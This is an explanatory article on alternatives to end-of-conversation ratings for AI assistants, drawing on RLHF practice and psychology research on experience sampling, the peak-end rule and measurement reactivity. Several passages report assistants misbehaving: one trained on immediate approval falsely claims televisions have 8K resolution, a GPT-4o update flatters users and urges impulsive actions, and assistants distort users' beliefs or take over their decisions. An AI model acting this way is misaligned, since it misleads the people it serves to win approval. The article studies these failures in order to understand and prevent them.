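# Alternatives to end-of-conversation ratings: hindsight, delayed-outcome and in-the-moment feedback for AI assistants

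## What is an end-of-conversation rating, and what could replace it?

An end-of-conversation rating is a user's judgement of a conversation with an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, given when the conversation ends or just after. It might be a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 5. Asking for a rating is one of the simplest ways to tell good conversations from bad ones. Developers use the ratings to compare versions of an assistant and sometimes to train the next one. They could also ask users for feedback during the conversation, survey them weeks later, check whether the task succeeded, or look at what users did with the answer.

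On Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to Anthropic, pressing either one shares the full text of the conversation with the company. Each rating is attached to a single response, although researchers may treat it as a judgment of the whole conversation up to that point. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, separately shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, this prompt records only the rating, and the company cannot use the answers to train its models.

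### How a rating becomes a training signal

The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to imitate examples of good answers. Next, raters compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, or give each answer a score. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to give higher numbers to the kind of answer people preferred. The reward model then stands in for the people. The assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and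 adjusts the assistant on the comparisons themselves.)

Developers rarely train assistants on ratings alone. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each affects how the assistant behaves. Developers also train on synthetic text generated from written principles. Still, training reinforces whatever scores well, so a consistent error in people's judgements can become a habit in the assistant. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF works well where people can judge success immediately, as with code that runs, but much less well for relationships and hard decisions, where the answer people welcome often isn't the useful one.

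### What a rating might stand for

Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and asks an assistant which of three sets to buy. The next day, the same user asks for help with a difficult message to a sister after a quarrel. The user gives each conversation a thumbs-up at the end. Each thumbs-up could mean any of three things.

The rating could stand for any of three things. Experienced value is how good or bad the interaction was for the person moment by moment. Remembered value is how good or bad the person later judges the whole interaction to have been. Downstream value is the good or harm that follows the conversation. For the television, downstream value depends on whether the set really shows 8K, and at what price. For the message, it depends on what happens between the sisters.

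The distinction between experience and memory comes from psychology and economics. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) starts from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment, which a person can report at the time. It shows that, under a set of normative rules that weight all moments equally, the total utility of an episode is the sum of instant utility over time, or the integral of *u(t)* from 0 to *T*, where *T* is when the episode ends. Remembered utility is the person's own rating of the episode afterwards. It can differ from the total because memory gives extra weight to the most intense moment and the last one (the peak-end rule). Suppose the television conversation brings ten irritating minutes at −1 each and a final minute of relief at +4. The total is −6, but a user who mostly remembers the relief may well press thumbs-up.

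An end-of-conversation rating is therefore a report from very recent memory. It is also partly a forecast, because the television has not arrived and the sister has not replied. The assistant influences that forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) centrally argues that if a confident answer raises the user's expectations, it also raises the rating, whether or not those expectations are sound. In one of the paper's simulated shopping examples, an assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

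End-of-conversation ratings can still reveal a customer's judgment of the whole exchange when their tone hides it. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 customer-support conversations, describes customers who stayed cooperative to the end and then gave the lowest score. In one case, a model that read the transcript recorded a neutral tone and predicted a satisfaction score of 4, but the customer, who had complained of "a definite run around", gave a 1.

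### The alternatives in order of time

Momentary sampling means asking people, at chosen moments during the conversation, how they feel or how things are going. It captures experience before memory has changed it. Implicit signals, which also begin during the conversation, are behaviours such as rephrasing a question or editing a draft. They show what the user did with an answer, and developers read them as feedback although the user did not intend them that way.

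An end-of-conversation rating records the evaluator's opinion when the conversation ends. Hindsight simulation also asks for a judgement at that point, but first shows the evaluator a simulated consequence of the interaction, so it records an opinion about a plausible outcome.

A task-outcome check can test whether the user got what they wanted without asking for anyone's opinion. It happens minutes or hours after the conversation, and sometimes much later. Follow-up surveys, sent hours, days or weeks afterwards, measure how valuable the user remembers the conversation being, a memory affected by any consequences so far. Return visits also come in this later period and are another implicit signal, showing that the user chose to come back.

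A follow-up question can come after a related event instead of on a fixed date. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation and again when it detects a related event. After a chat about travel, for instance, an email confirming a booking might prompt the second request. BITE watches for nine topics, including shopping, email drafting and relationship advice. It uses the related event only as a cue to ask, since a booking email does not prove that the assistant's advice led to the booking.

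The table shows what each measure might record for the television and the message. The entries are invented, but all of them could come from the same user.

| Measure | When | The television | The message to a sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary sampling | During | Impatience at a long list of features, then relief at a clear recommendation | Dread while describing the quarrel, then calm as a draft appears |
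| Implicit signals | During and just after | The user clicks through to a shop | The user copies the draft and changes one sentence |
| End-of-conversation rating | At the close | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-up |
| Hindsight simulation | At the close, after a simulated outcome | A low score, because the simulated set lacks 8K | A lower score, because the simulated sister takes offence |
| Task-outcome check | Minutes to days later | Failure: the specification sheet lists 4K | A reply arrived, which settles little |
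| Follow-up survey | Days or weeks later | Regret about the purchase | "We're talking again, but it didn't sound like me" |
| Return visit | Days or weeks later | The user comes back to ask about refunds | The user comes back for help with the next message |

Downstream value is easier to score for the television than for the message to a sister because it depends largely on facts. Liang and colleagues have a formula for purchases, but nobody has a comparable one for such a message. A purchase scores −1 if the product fails the customer's requirement, and buying nothing scores 0. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 scores 0.8.

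The last row of the table can mislead, because a count of return visits doesn't distinguish a satisfied user from one who comes back to ask about refunds. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the two. Anyone who inferred the patient's experience from those choices would wrongly conclude that the toasters were equally good.

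### When approval at the time misleads

The television example shows how a thumbs-up could go wrong, and there is evidence that something like this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study Anthropic published with researchers at ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs (reality distortion), if the user hands moral verdicts over to the assistant (value judgement distortion), or if the assistant largely takes over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values (action distortion). One Claude model screened out conversations such as routine coding, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of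 the stronger model's grades that were compared with human labels fell within one level of them.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The risk was much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would include the message to the sister, had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

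To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the whole set. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate.

When the transcript contained signs that the distortion had taken effect, the thumbs-up rate for actions and value judgements fell substantially below the baseline. In the December conversations, the researchers had found a group of about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives or people they were courting messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations above the baseline, presumably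 because they did not know that anything had gone wrong. A later rating can therefore correct an earlier one only if the user has learned of the problem by then.

These comparisons have three limitations. The drop after regret is partly a product of the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret among other signs, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The figure for value judgements may rest on few cases, because the same method found none in the 1.5 million December conversations. No user rated the same advice both before and after acting on it.

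The higher approval for risky conversations has a different weakness. These conversations became more common over the period, while approval in general also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The study compares them with a single baseline for all fourteen months, so some of the gap may come from when they took place. If they had all taken place in the months with the highest approval, timing alone would put their expected approval rate about four points above the baseline. Despite these objections, the data support a more modest finding, that users showed no sign of rating risky conversations lower at the time. This still matters for anyone who trains models on thumbs ratings.

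A bias in users' ratings does not automatically pass into a model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not reliably prevent them either.

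OpenAI had already seen user approval go wrong in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. According to its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

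The checks before release did not catch the problem. Small trials with real users went well, but they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the model was tested partly on user approval, which had also helped train it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it because the measured results were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

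This is a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake. It gives no figures for the effect of the thumbs signal, and the update included several changes at once. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports mixed findings on whether RLHF causes sycophancy and traces part of the confusion to measurement. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. That count depends both on how far the objection moves the model and on how strongly the model favored its answer before the objection, and the later stages of training mostly change the second. The GPT-4o episode is better evidence about the danger of adding raw approval to the reward, and then checking the result with more approval, than about RLHF in general.

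### Cost, response bias and closeness to experienced value

Three criteria matter most in judging a replacement for the rating. The first is the burden on users and developers. A thumbs-up takes a second and arrives at once, whereas a follow-up survey takes the user several minutes and may reach the developer weeks later. Anderson and colleagues add that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, which makes it harder to tell which answer deserves credit or blame. Users may also have to give up some privacy. BITE, for example, asks users whether they will share the browsing they did between the conversation and the later event.

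Response bias is the difference between the answers a measure collects and those it would collect if everyone replied candidly. It can arise because a question pushes people towards a particular reply, or because the people who reply differ from those who don't (non-response bias). The rated conversations in the Claude.ai study came from people who chose to press a button, and Anthropic expects very good and very bad conversations to be over-represented.

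Closeness to experienced value is how well a measure reflects what the interaction was like for the person as it happened. A measure that does this badly can still be useful. The user who bought the wrong television may have enjoyed the whole conversation, so a survey that records their later regret is a poor guide to that experience, though a good one to the purchase. Kahneman and colleagues limit their own theory similarly, applying it only where someone has already judged, on separate grounds, that experience is a relevant standard for the outcome. Experience is clearly relevant when someone chats for company, but when someone wants advice about a quarrel, an uncomfortable half-hour may be exactly what they need.

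## How do reports made during an experience differ from reports made afterwards?

Checking how well a rating reflects an experience requires a separate record made during it. Psychologists have collected such records since the 1970s, using methods now known as the experience sampling method and ecological momentary assessment ("ecological" because people answer in their ordinary surroundings, outside the laboratory). Many have also asked the same people to report again afterwards. These later reports distinguish better days from worse ones fairly well. But in hindsight, people tend to describe their feelings, especially unpleasant ones, as more intense than they reported at the time, and the way an episode ends can influence what they report.

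### How momentary sampling works

The researcher first decides when to ask. Prompts at random times can sample any moment, and people can't prepare for them. Fixed intervals suit short episodes, such as a medical procedure during which the patient is asked a question every minute. Prompts can also follow an event, such as a quarrel or a user pointing out an assistant's mistake. Event prompts capture moments that random ones would usually miss, but the average of the responses describes only moments of that kind.

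To collect reports during an experience, researchers usually have people wear an electronic device for a period such as a week and answer a short survey when it prompts them at various times of day, according to the National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013). In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) mailed smartphones to 315 American adults and prompted them five times a day for seven days, at random times roughly three to four hours apart. Unanswered prompts expired after 15 minutes, so participants could not answer them from memory in the evening. They answered 93% of the prompts.

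The wording of a question also affects how much memory it requires. "How happy do you feel right now?" requires none, whereas a question about the last two hours requires some. In a study of physical activity, Toledo and colleagues randomly assigned people to report on either the last five minutes or the last two hours. Only the two-hour reports increasingly diverged from a motion sensor's readings over the week.

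Finally, the researcher combines the answers. In *How was your day?*, Neubauer, Scott and colleagues (2020) had people rate nine feelings from 0 to 100 at each prompt. They averaged the five unpleasant feelings into one score and the four pleasant feelings into another, then averaged each score across the day. This kind of mean describes a typical moment, and multiplying it by the length of the episode gives a total.

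### Adding up the moments

A mean ignores how long an episode lasted. The total utility that Kahneman and colleagues define takes length into account, and they derive it from a few rules:

- Adding a stretch of neutral experience, neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

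These three rules hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*, where *u*(*t*) is the reported quality of the moment *t* and *v* is a function that never decreases and equals 0 at the neutral point. The formula needs *v* because the three rules use only the order of the ratings, so a 6 is better than a 5 by an unspecified amount. Under a fourth rule, adding the same number of points to two episodes for the same length of time never changes which of them is better. A point is then worth the same anywhere on the scale, so *v* is no longer needed and the plain integral ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t* ranks the episodes. With ratings taken at equal intervals, this integral is calculated by measuring each rating from the neutral point, adding them up and multiplying by the length of the interval.

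If an experience is scored by adding up its moment-by-moment ratings, the order of the moments doesn't matter. Ten good minutes followed by a bad one have the same total as a bad minute followed by ten good ones. A bad minute may well feel different after ten good ones, but Kahneman and colleagues answer that the ratings must already include any such effect. Someone who spent the morning playing tennis will find a strenuous afternoon walk less appealing, but will also give lower ratings during the walk, so the sum needs no further correction. This method is demanding for raters, who have to use the scale in the same way throughout and recognise the neutral point when they are at it.

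When two episodes differ in length, the choice of neutral point can change which has the higher total, counted as the sum of each minute's distance from neutral. On a scale from 0 to 10, a five-minute conversation might average 6.4 and a ten-minute one stay at 6. The longer conversation has the higher total if 5 is neutral (10 against 7), but the shorter one does if 6 is neutral (2 against 0). A developer who added up scores from 1 to 5 without a neutral point would reward an assistant for long conversations.

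### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

In its exact form, the peak-end rule predicts how people will judge an experience afterwards from the average of just two ratings made during it, the peak and the last. The length of the experience has little or no effect of its own on their judgment, a finding called duration neglect. People looking back therefore don't seem to add up their experience moment by moment. Kahneman and colleagues explain both findings by supposing that people construct a representative moment from a few striking ones and judge the whole experience by it. That representative moment leaves out duration, even when people know how long the experience lasted.

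Suppose that two users each rate a conversation at five equal intervals, on a scale from 0 to 10 with 5 as neutral.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Under the peak-end rule, people remember an experience as the average of its most intense moment and its last. Conversation A begins badly, with a low of 3, but ends with the problem solved, so its best moment, rated 8, is also its last. Conversation B goes smoothly, with a high of 7, until the assistant gets something wrong at the end and the rating falls to 4. B was the better experience on average, and also in total, because the two lasted equally long. But users who remember by the peak-end rule will give A the higher rating, 8 against 5.5 if the most intense moment is the best one, and 5.5 against 4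 if it is the worst.

B's lead in the mean depends on the fourth rule, that all points are worth the same. When each set of ratings is sorted from worst to best, B leads by a total of seven points across the first four places, and A leads by one point in the last, 8 to 7. For A to be the better experience, the step from 7 to 8 would have to be worth more than B's seven points combined.

Now suppose the developer asks only twice per conversation, to spare the users. There are ten ways to pick two moments out of five. If the prompts come at the same two moments in both conversations, B has the higher mean in six cases, A in three, and they tie in one. The three pairs that wrongly favor A all include the last moment but not the first. The estimate for A ranges from 3.5 to 7, and the estimate for B is either 5.5 or 7.

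Random timing makes this error tolerable when many people answer. The ten possible estimates for A average exactly 5.2, and those for B average 6.4, so the errors cancel over many such conversations. They don't cancel on a fixed schedule. A developer who always asks at the fourth and fifth moments will get 7 for A and 5.5 for B, however many users reply. Two random prompts are also poor at finding a peak, and would catch A's best moment only four times in ten.

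### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

The first evidence for the peak-end rule came from short, simple episodes. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people plotless film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. Viewers turned a knob to report their feelings continuously, then judged each clip overall after it ended. The average of their peak and final ratings correlated with the later judgement at 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. With that average held constant, the correlation between duration and the later judgement was close to zero.

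Kahneman and colleagues describe another experiment, which tested whether people's choices follow their memories. Thirty-two people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Half did the long trial first. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased at the end. Most could correctly say how long each trial had lasted, so they weren't confused about time. When researchers presented two such trials side by side as hypothetical options, nearly everyone avoided the extra discomfort. The mistake appears when people consult their memories one at a time, which is roughly how users rate conversations.

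Redelmeier and Kahneman's *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996) included 154 colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital. Most of them reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during the procedure and later rated the total pain. That later rating correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average, which is the average of the worst and final discomfort, and at 0.03 with the procedure's duration, although durations varied widely (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort minute by minute instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings about as well (0.71).

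*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in. Those with the extended ending reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a 10-centimetre line). Fewer of them ranked it as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences (8.3% against 14.0%).

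Doctors assigned the endings at random, so the trial is good evidence that an ending can change a memory, though the change was modest, at about a tenth of the original rating. The trial is weaker evidence that people will remember a procedure with more total pain as less painful. The extended procedures were only about a minute longer on average, and their average pain was, if anything, slightly lower, so total pain (duration multiplied by average pain) was about the same in both groups.

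### Do peaks and ends matter beyond the average?

In the 2003 trial, patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with either their worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33) alone. The peak-end rule is harder to test than it looks because an episode with a painful peak and a painful end usually has a high average too, so a rating that reflected only the average would also correlate with both.

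Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from earlier research. The peak-end measure correlated with people's later evaluations at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and the correlation was robust across the conditions they examined. The peak (the most intense moment) and the end predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, while duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end, so a researcher who has only those two moments can predict an evaluation about as accurately as one who has the whole record. This does not establish whether the evaluation differs from the average.

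*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the peak and the end of an experience help predict later ratings once the average is accounted for. For four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland answered four or five random prompts a day, giving 131,575 momentary ratings of happiness. Afterwards they all rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". Some also rated how happy they had been over the past four weeks, and others estimated the average of their own momentary answers.

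The average of the momentary ratings explained 45.7% of the differences in how people rated the general statement. Adding each person's best moment and last moment raised this to 48.1%. For the question about the past four weeks, the last moment had a small effect and the best moment had none. When people estimated their own average, neither had a detectable effect. Longer stretches mattered more than single moments. A good final week clearly influenced how people judged the month, even after allowing for the month's average.

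If a remembered score is a blend of the mean and the peak-end average, conversation A scores higher than conversation B only if the peak-end average gets at least about a third of the weight. Converted into rating points, Scharbert and colleagues' weights for the general statement are about 68% for the mean, 21% for the best moment and 11% for the last moment. With those weights, users would remember B as slightly better, at 6.3 to A's 6.1.

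The month-long mood study covers a much longer period than a ten-minute chat. It could also understate the influence of peaks and endings, because four or five prompts a day will miss many real peaks and the last prompt may come hours before the final survey. As Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge, the laboratory experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A conversation with an assistant is also short, but the user is active and can feel relief and irritation within the same minute. The influence of its ending probably falls somewhere between what the two kinds of study found, but they don't establish where.

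### How large is the gap?

*A Comparison of Affect Ratings Obtained with Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2010) calls momentary sampling the recognised method of choice for measuring feelings in everyday life, but warns that it can demand a lot of participants. A less demanding substitute is the day reconstruction method, which Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). People go back over the previous day, episode by episode, and report what they were doing and how they felt. The version that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes has twelve items, four positive and eight negative, which people score from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Because the method also records how people spent their time, researchers can weight each episode by its length.

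In the 2004 paper, the reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This suggests that reconstructions can capture general patterns, such as which activities people enjoy, but it doesn't check each woman's reconstruction against her own feelings at the time. The equivalent method for an assistant would be to show users the transcript afterwards and ask them to rate it section by section.

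Miron-Shatz, Stone and Kahneman (2009), in *Memories of yesterday's emotions*, asked women in two studies (810 and 615 participants) to rate the episodes of the previous day and also the day overall. The overall ratings showed more intense feelings than the episode ratings did, both pleasant and unpleasant, and the difference was larger for unpleasant feelings. Psychologists call this difference the memory-experience gap. However, both sets of ratings came from memory, since the women rated the episodes a day later.

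In Neubauer and colleagues' first study, 242 adults in the Bronx, aged 25 to 65, rated their current feelings five times a day for two weeks and rated the whole day before going to bed. Their evening ratings of unpleasant feelings were about 3 points higher, out of 100, than the average of that day's earlier ratings. Ratings of pleasant feelings did not differ significantly. The gap for unpleasant feelings was smaller among older participants, falling from 4.3 points among those aged 25 to 40 to 1.6 among those aged 53 to 65.

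The gaps were larger over four weeks. Scharbert and colleagues found that people remembered being happier than their momentary ratings had shown, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also remembered more anxiety and stress, by 1.2 and 1.1 standard deviations. Asking people to estimate the average of their momentary answers cut the anxiety and stress gaps roughly in half, to 0.67 and 0.46. Energy levels showed no reliable gap, so researchers can't apply one correction to every feeling.

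Leertouwer, Schuurman and Vermunt (2022), in *Are retrospective assessments means of people's experiences?*, note that researchers generally attribute the higher retrospective scores to a bias towards salient experiences. Anvari, Moeck and colleagues (2024), in *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, offer a different explanation. They asked 399 people to rate their feelings each day for a week. At the end, participants rated the week as a whole and rated each day again from memory.

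As usual, people rated the week higher than the average of its days. But when they rated single days from memory, they gave lower ratings than they had during the week. If memory inflated feelings in general, those ratings should have been higher. Anvari and colleagues suggest that people sum up their feelings differently over different lengths of time. Perhaps people asked about a whole week think of the times when they felt something strongly, while people asked about one day consider whatever that day was like.

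The participants were an online convenience sample, and a rating at the end of a day already involves some memory, so the result needs to be repeated with reports made during the experience. If it holds, even a user who remembered every minute of a conversation perfectly might give it an end-of-conversation rating that differs from the average of their moment-by-moment ratings.

### Where later reports do well

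A gap in level matters less when the aim is to compare, because if everyone's evening rating is 3 points too high, the better day still gets the better score. In the Bronx study, people who reported more unpleasant feelings during the day almost always reported more in the evening too, with a correlation above 0.9. Evening ratings were less reliable for telling one person's good days from their bad days. The day's average momentary rating explained about 35% of the day-to-day variation in a person's evening ratings of unpleasant feelings and 38% for pleasant ones, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.6.

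The same reasoning applies to assistants only if their conversations end in similar ways. If one version usually ends with a cheerful summary and another stops as soon as the work is done, the summary could raise the first version's ratings in every conversation, and collecting more ratings would not remove the error.

Later reports can match momentary ratings more closely when people are asked to estimate their average experience. In the study by Scharbert and colleagues, the average momentary rating correlated at 0.74 with people's estimates of their own average, compared with 0.58 for their answers to the plain question about the past four weeks. Kahneman and colleagues proposed something similar in 1997. They suggested asking separately how long an episode lasted and how good or bad it was on average, then having the researcher multiply the two. A developer could ask users only the second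 question at the end of a conversation, since the software already records how long they talked. This would take no more effort than a thumbs-up.

Reports made during an experience have faults too. Neubauer and colleagues point out that frequent interruptions may lead people to answer carelessly, and *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which careless answers became more common as people received more prompts. A difference between the two kinds of report therefore doesn't prove that the later one is wrong.

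Reports made afterwards predict people's choices better than reports made during the experience. Redelmeier and colleagues followed their colonoscopy patients for a median of 5.3 years. Of those who had ranked the procedure as the worst on the list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned for another, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it as the least bad. The pain that patients had reported minute by minute did not significantly predict whether they returned. It is less clear that changing patients' memory of the procedure affects whether they return. Of the patients given the gentler ending, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found.

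## Does asking people to rate a conversation while it goes on change it?

Asking people about an experience while they are having it can change the experience or how they report it. This effect, called measurement reactivity, is usually small in studies of daily life. *The observer in the Pocket* (Allmeta, 2026), a dissertation on diet-tracking apps, reports that meta-analyses across several health behaviours put it between 0.06 and 0.28 standard deviations. An effect of 0.06 would move a person from the middle of a group to about the 52nd percentile, and one of 0.28 to about the 61st.

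Suppose an assistant asks for a score after every answer, and a user's scores slip from 5 to 4 during the conversation, although the answers are as good as before. The questions may have made the conversation more tiresome, in which case the developer is measuring a different experience from the one other users have. Or the user may feel the same as before but score more strictly, so a score from turn 20 no longer means the same as a score from turn 2. Stone and colleagues point out that researchers can tell these two apart only if they have an objective measurement of whatever people are reporting on. Researchers rarely have such a measurement for feelings.

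### How a question interferes

A question draws attention to whatever it asks about, and people who notice a gap between what they are doing and what they would like to do may start to close it. Allmeta describes a pedometer study in which step counts rose significantly only when participants had to write them in a diary, so recording seems to have mattered more than being watched. In Allmeta's own study, 82 people logged what they ate for eight days. Logging changed their fruit and vegetable eating but not their snacking. The effect was strongest among people who had used detailed trackers before and were recording something they thought easy to change. A user who has to grade every answer might likewise read more critically or write clearer requests, both of which are easy to change.

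After a few rating prompts, people also know what they will be asked and may adjust their behaviour before the next one. For example, someone who expects a rating box under every answer may read each answer in order to grade it.

People's standards can also shift as they give ratings. Stone and colleagues cite research on an anxiety questionnaire in which people set a higher bar for calling themselves anxious as they worked through the items. An extreme experience can also change how people use a scale. For example, pain that someone once called severe can seem moderate after childbirth. Similarly, after one brilliant answer from an assistant, a user might give the next good one a 4 instead of a 5. In a related pattern called initial elevation, people report stronger negative feelings at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. Four studies found this pattern, with small to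 medium effects. It can make people's mood seem to improve when they have only got used to the questions.

Fatigue is another concern. Among 706 American adults who answered up to 42 prompts in a week, response times fell by 32%, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. That could be a harmless effect of practice. Another study that Stone and colleagues cite is more worrying, because extremely fast answers, a sign that people aren't reading the question, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts.

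### How researchers test for it

If asking people for ratings changes them, asking more often should change them more, so one test is to vary the number of prompts at random. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, assigned 313 students to either three or nine prompts a day for a week. The students rated their mood at each prompt. Three times a day, both groups also rated how easy the mood rating had been and how certain they felt about it, as a measure of emotional clarity.

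Clarity rose by 0.05 points a day on a 7-point scale, or 0.28 over the week, while mood showed no trend. Clarity did not rise significantly faster with nine prompts a day than with three, and Ottenstein and colleagues conclude that three are enough to produce the effect. They may be right, but every student received prompts, so the study can't rule out that clarity would have risen anyway. It also doesn't show that frequency is irrelevant. Within the margin of error, the nine-prompt group could have gained up to 0.07 points a day more than the three-prompt group, which is larger than the average rise. Practice could also explain the rise, because people who have answered the same mood questions a dozen times will find them easier, whether or not they understand their feelings any better.

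A much longer study found no such effect. Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues (2023), in *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment*, followed 132 people through a year of weight-loss treatment and sent them one, two or four random prompts a day, varying the number at random. People completed an average of 1,062 short surveys, which included questions about whether they were eating and whether they had planned to. Those who completed more surveys did not change more in how much they restrained their eating, how easily they lost control of it or how hungry they felt. An extra 100 surveys made a difference of −0.01 points on the restraint scale, which runs from 0 to 21 (95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.43).

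This null result is precise, but it answers a narrow question. All the participants were already recording their food, exercise and weight every day as part of the treatment, so additional surveys could do little to make them more self-aware. Even the person who answered least completed 673 surveys. The study therefore compares frequent questioning with slightly more frequent questioning, and provides little evidence about the effect of asking a few questions rather than none.

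Another test compares behaviour just before a prompt with behaviour just after it. Chen, Demers and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Combination of Accelerometry and Ecological Momentary Assessment*, put motion sensors on both wrists of 30 people who had had a stroke and asked them six times a day, for five days, how they were using their weaker arm. Movement did not differ between the ten minutes before a prompt and the ten minutes after. But the time people spent using the weaker arm by itself rose from 38.5 minutes on the first day to 52.7 on the fourth and 50.9 on the fifth. One participant described becoming aware of how little they used the arm. A developer who checked only the turn after each rating prompt could miss a similarly slow change. The stroke study had no group that wore the sensors without being asked the questions, so an unusually quiet first day could also explain part of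 the rise.

Similar comparisons over a whole study period have detected no change. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (2026) compared people's smartphone use before and after 21 surveys and found no significant difference in total time or online socialising. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* (2019), participants reported on only one kind of emotion for a week, with no detectable effect on their mood or depressive symptoms. According to that paper, the studies that did find reactivity ran for two to six weeks.

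To tell whether only the reporting has changed, researchers need a separate measure to compare the reports with. The motion sensors in the study by Toledo and colleagues recorded fairly stable activity over the week, so the drift in the two-hour reports must have come from the reporting. People in that group overstated their activity by 15.2 minutes per hour on the first day, 11.9 on the fourth and 13.6 on the seventh. The overstatement in the five-minute reports was larger, at about 20 minutes per hour, but fairly steady. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been more active all week because they were taking part, which the study could not detect without an unmonitored group.

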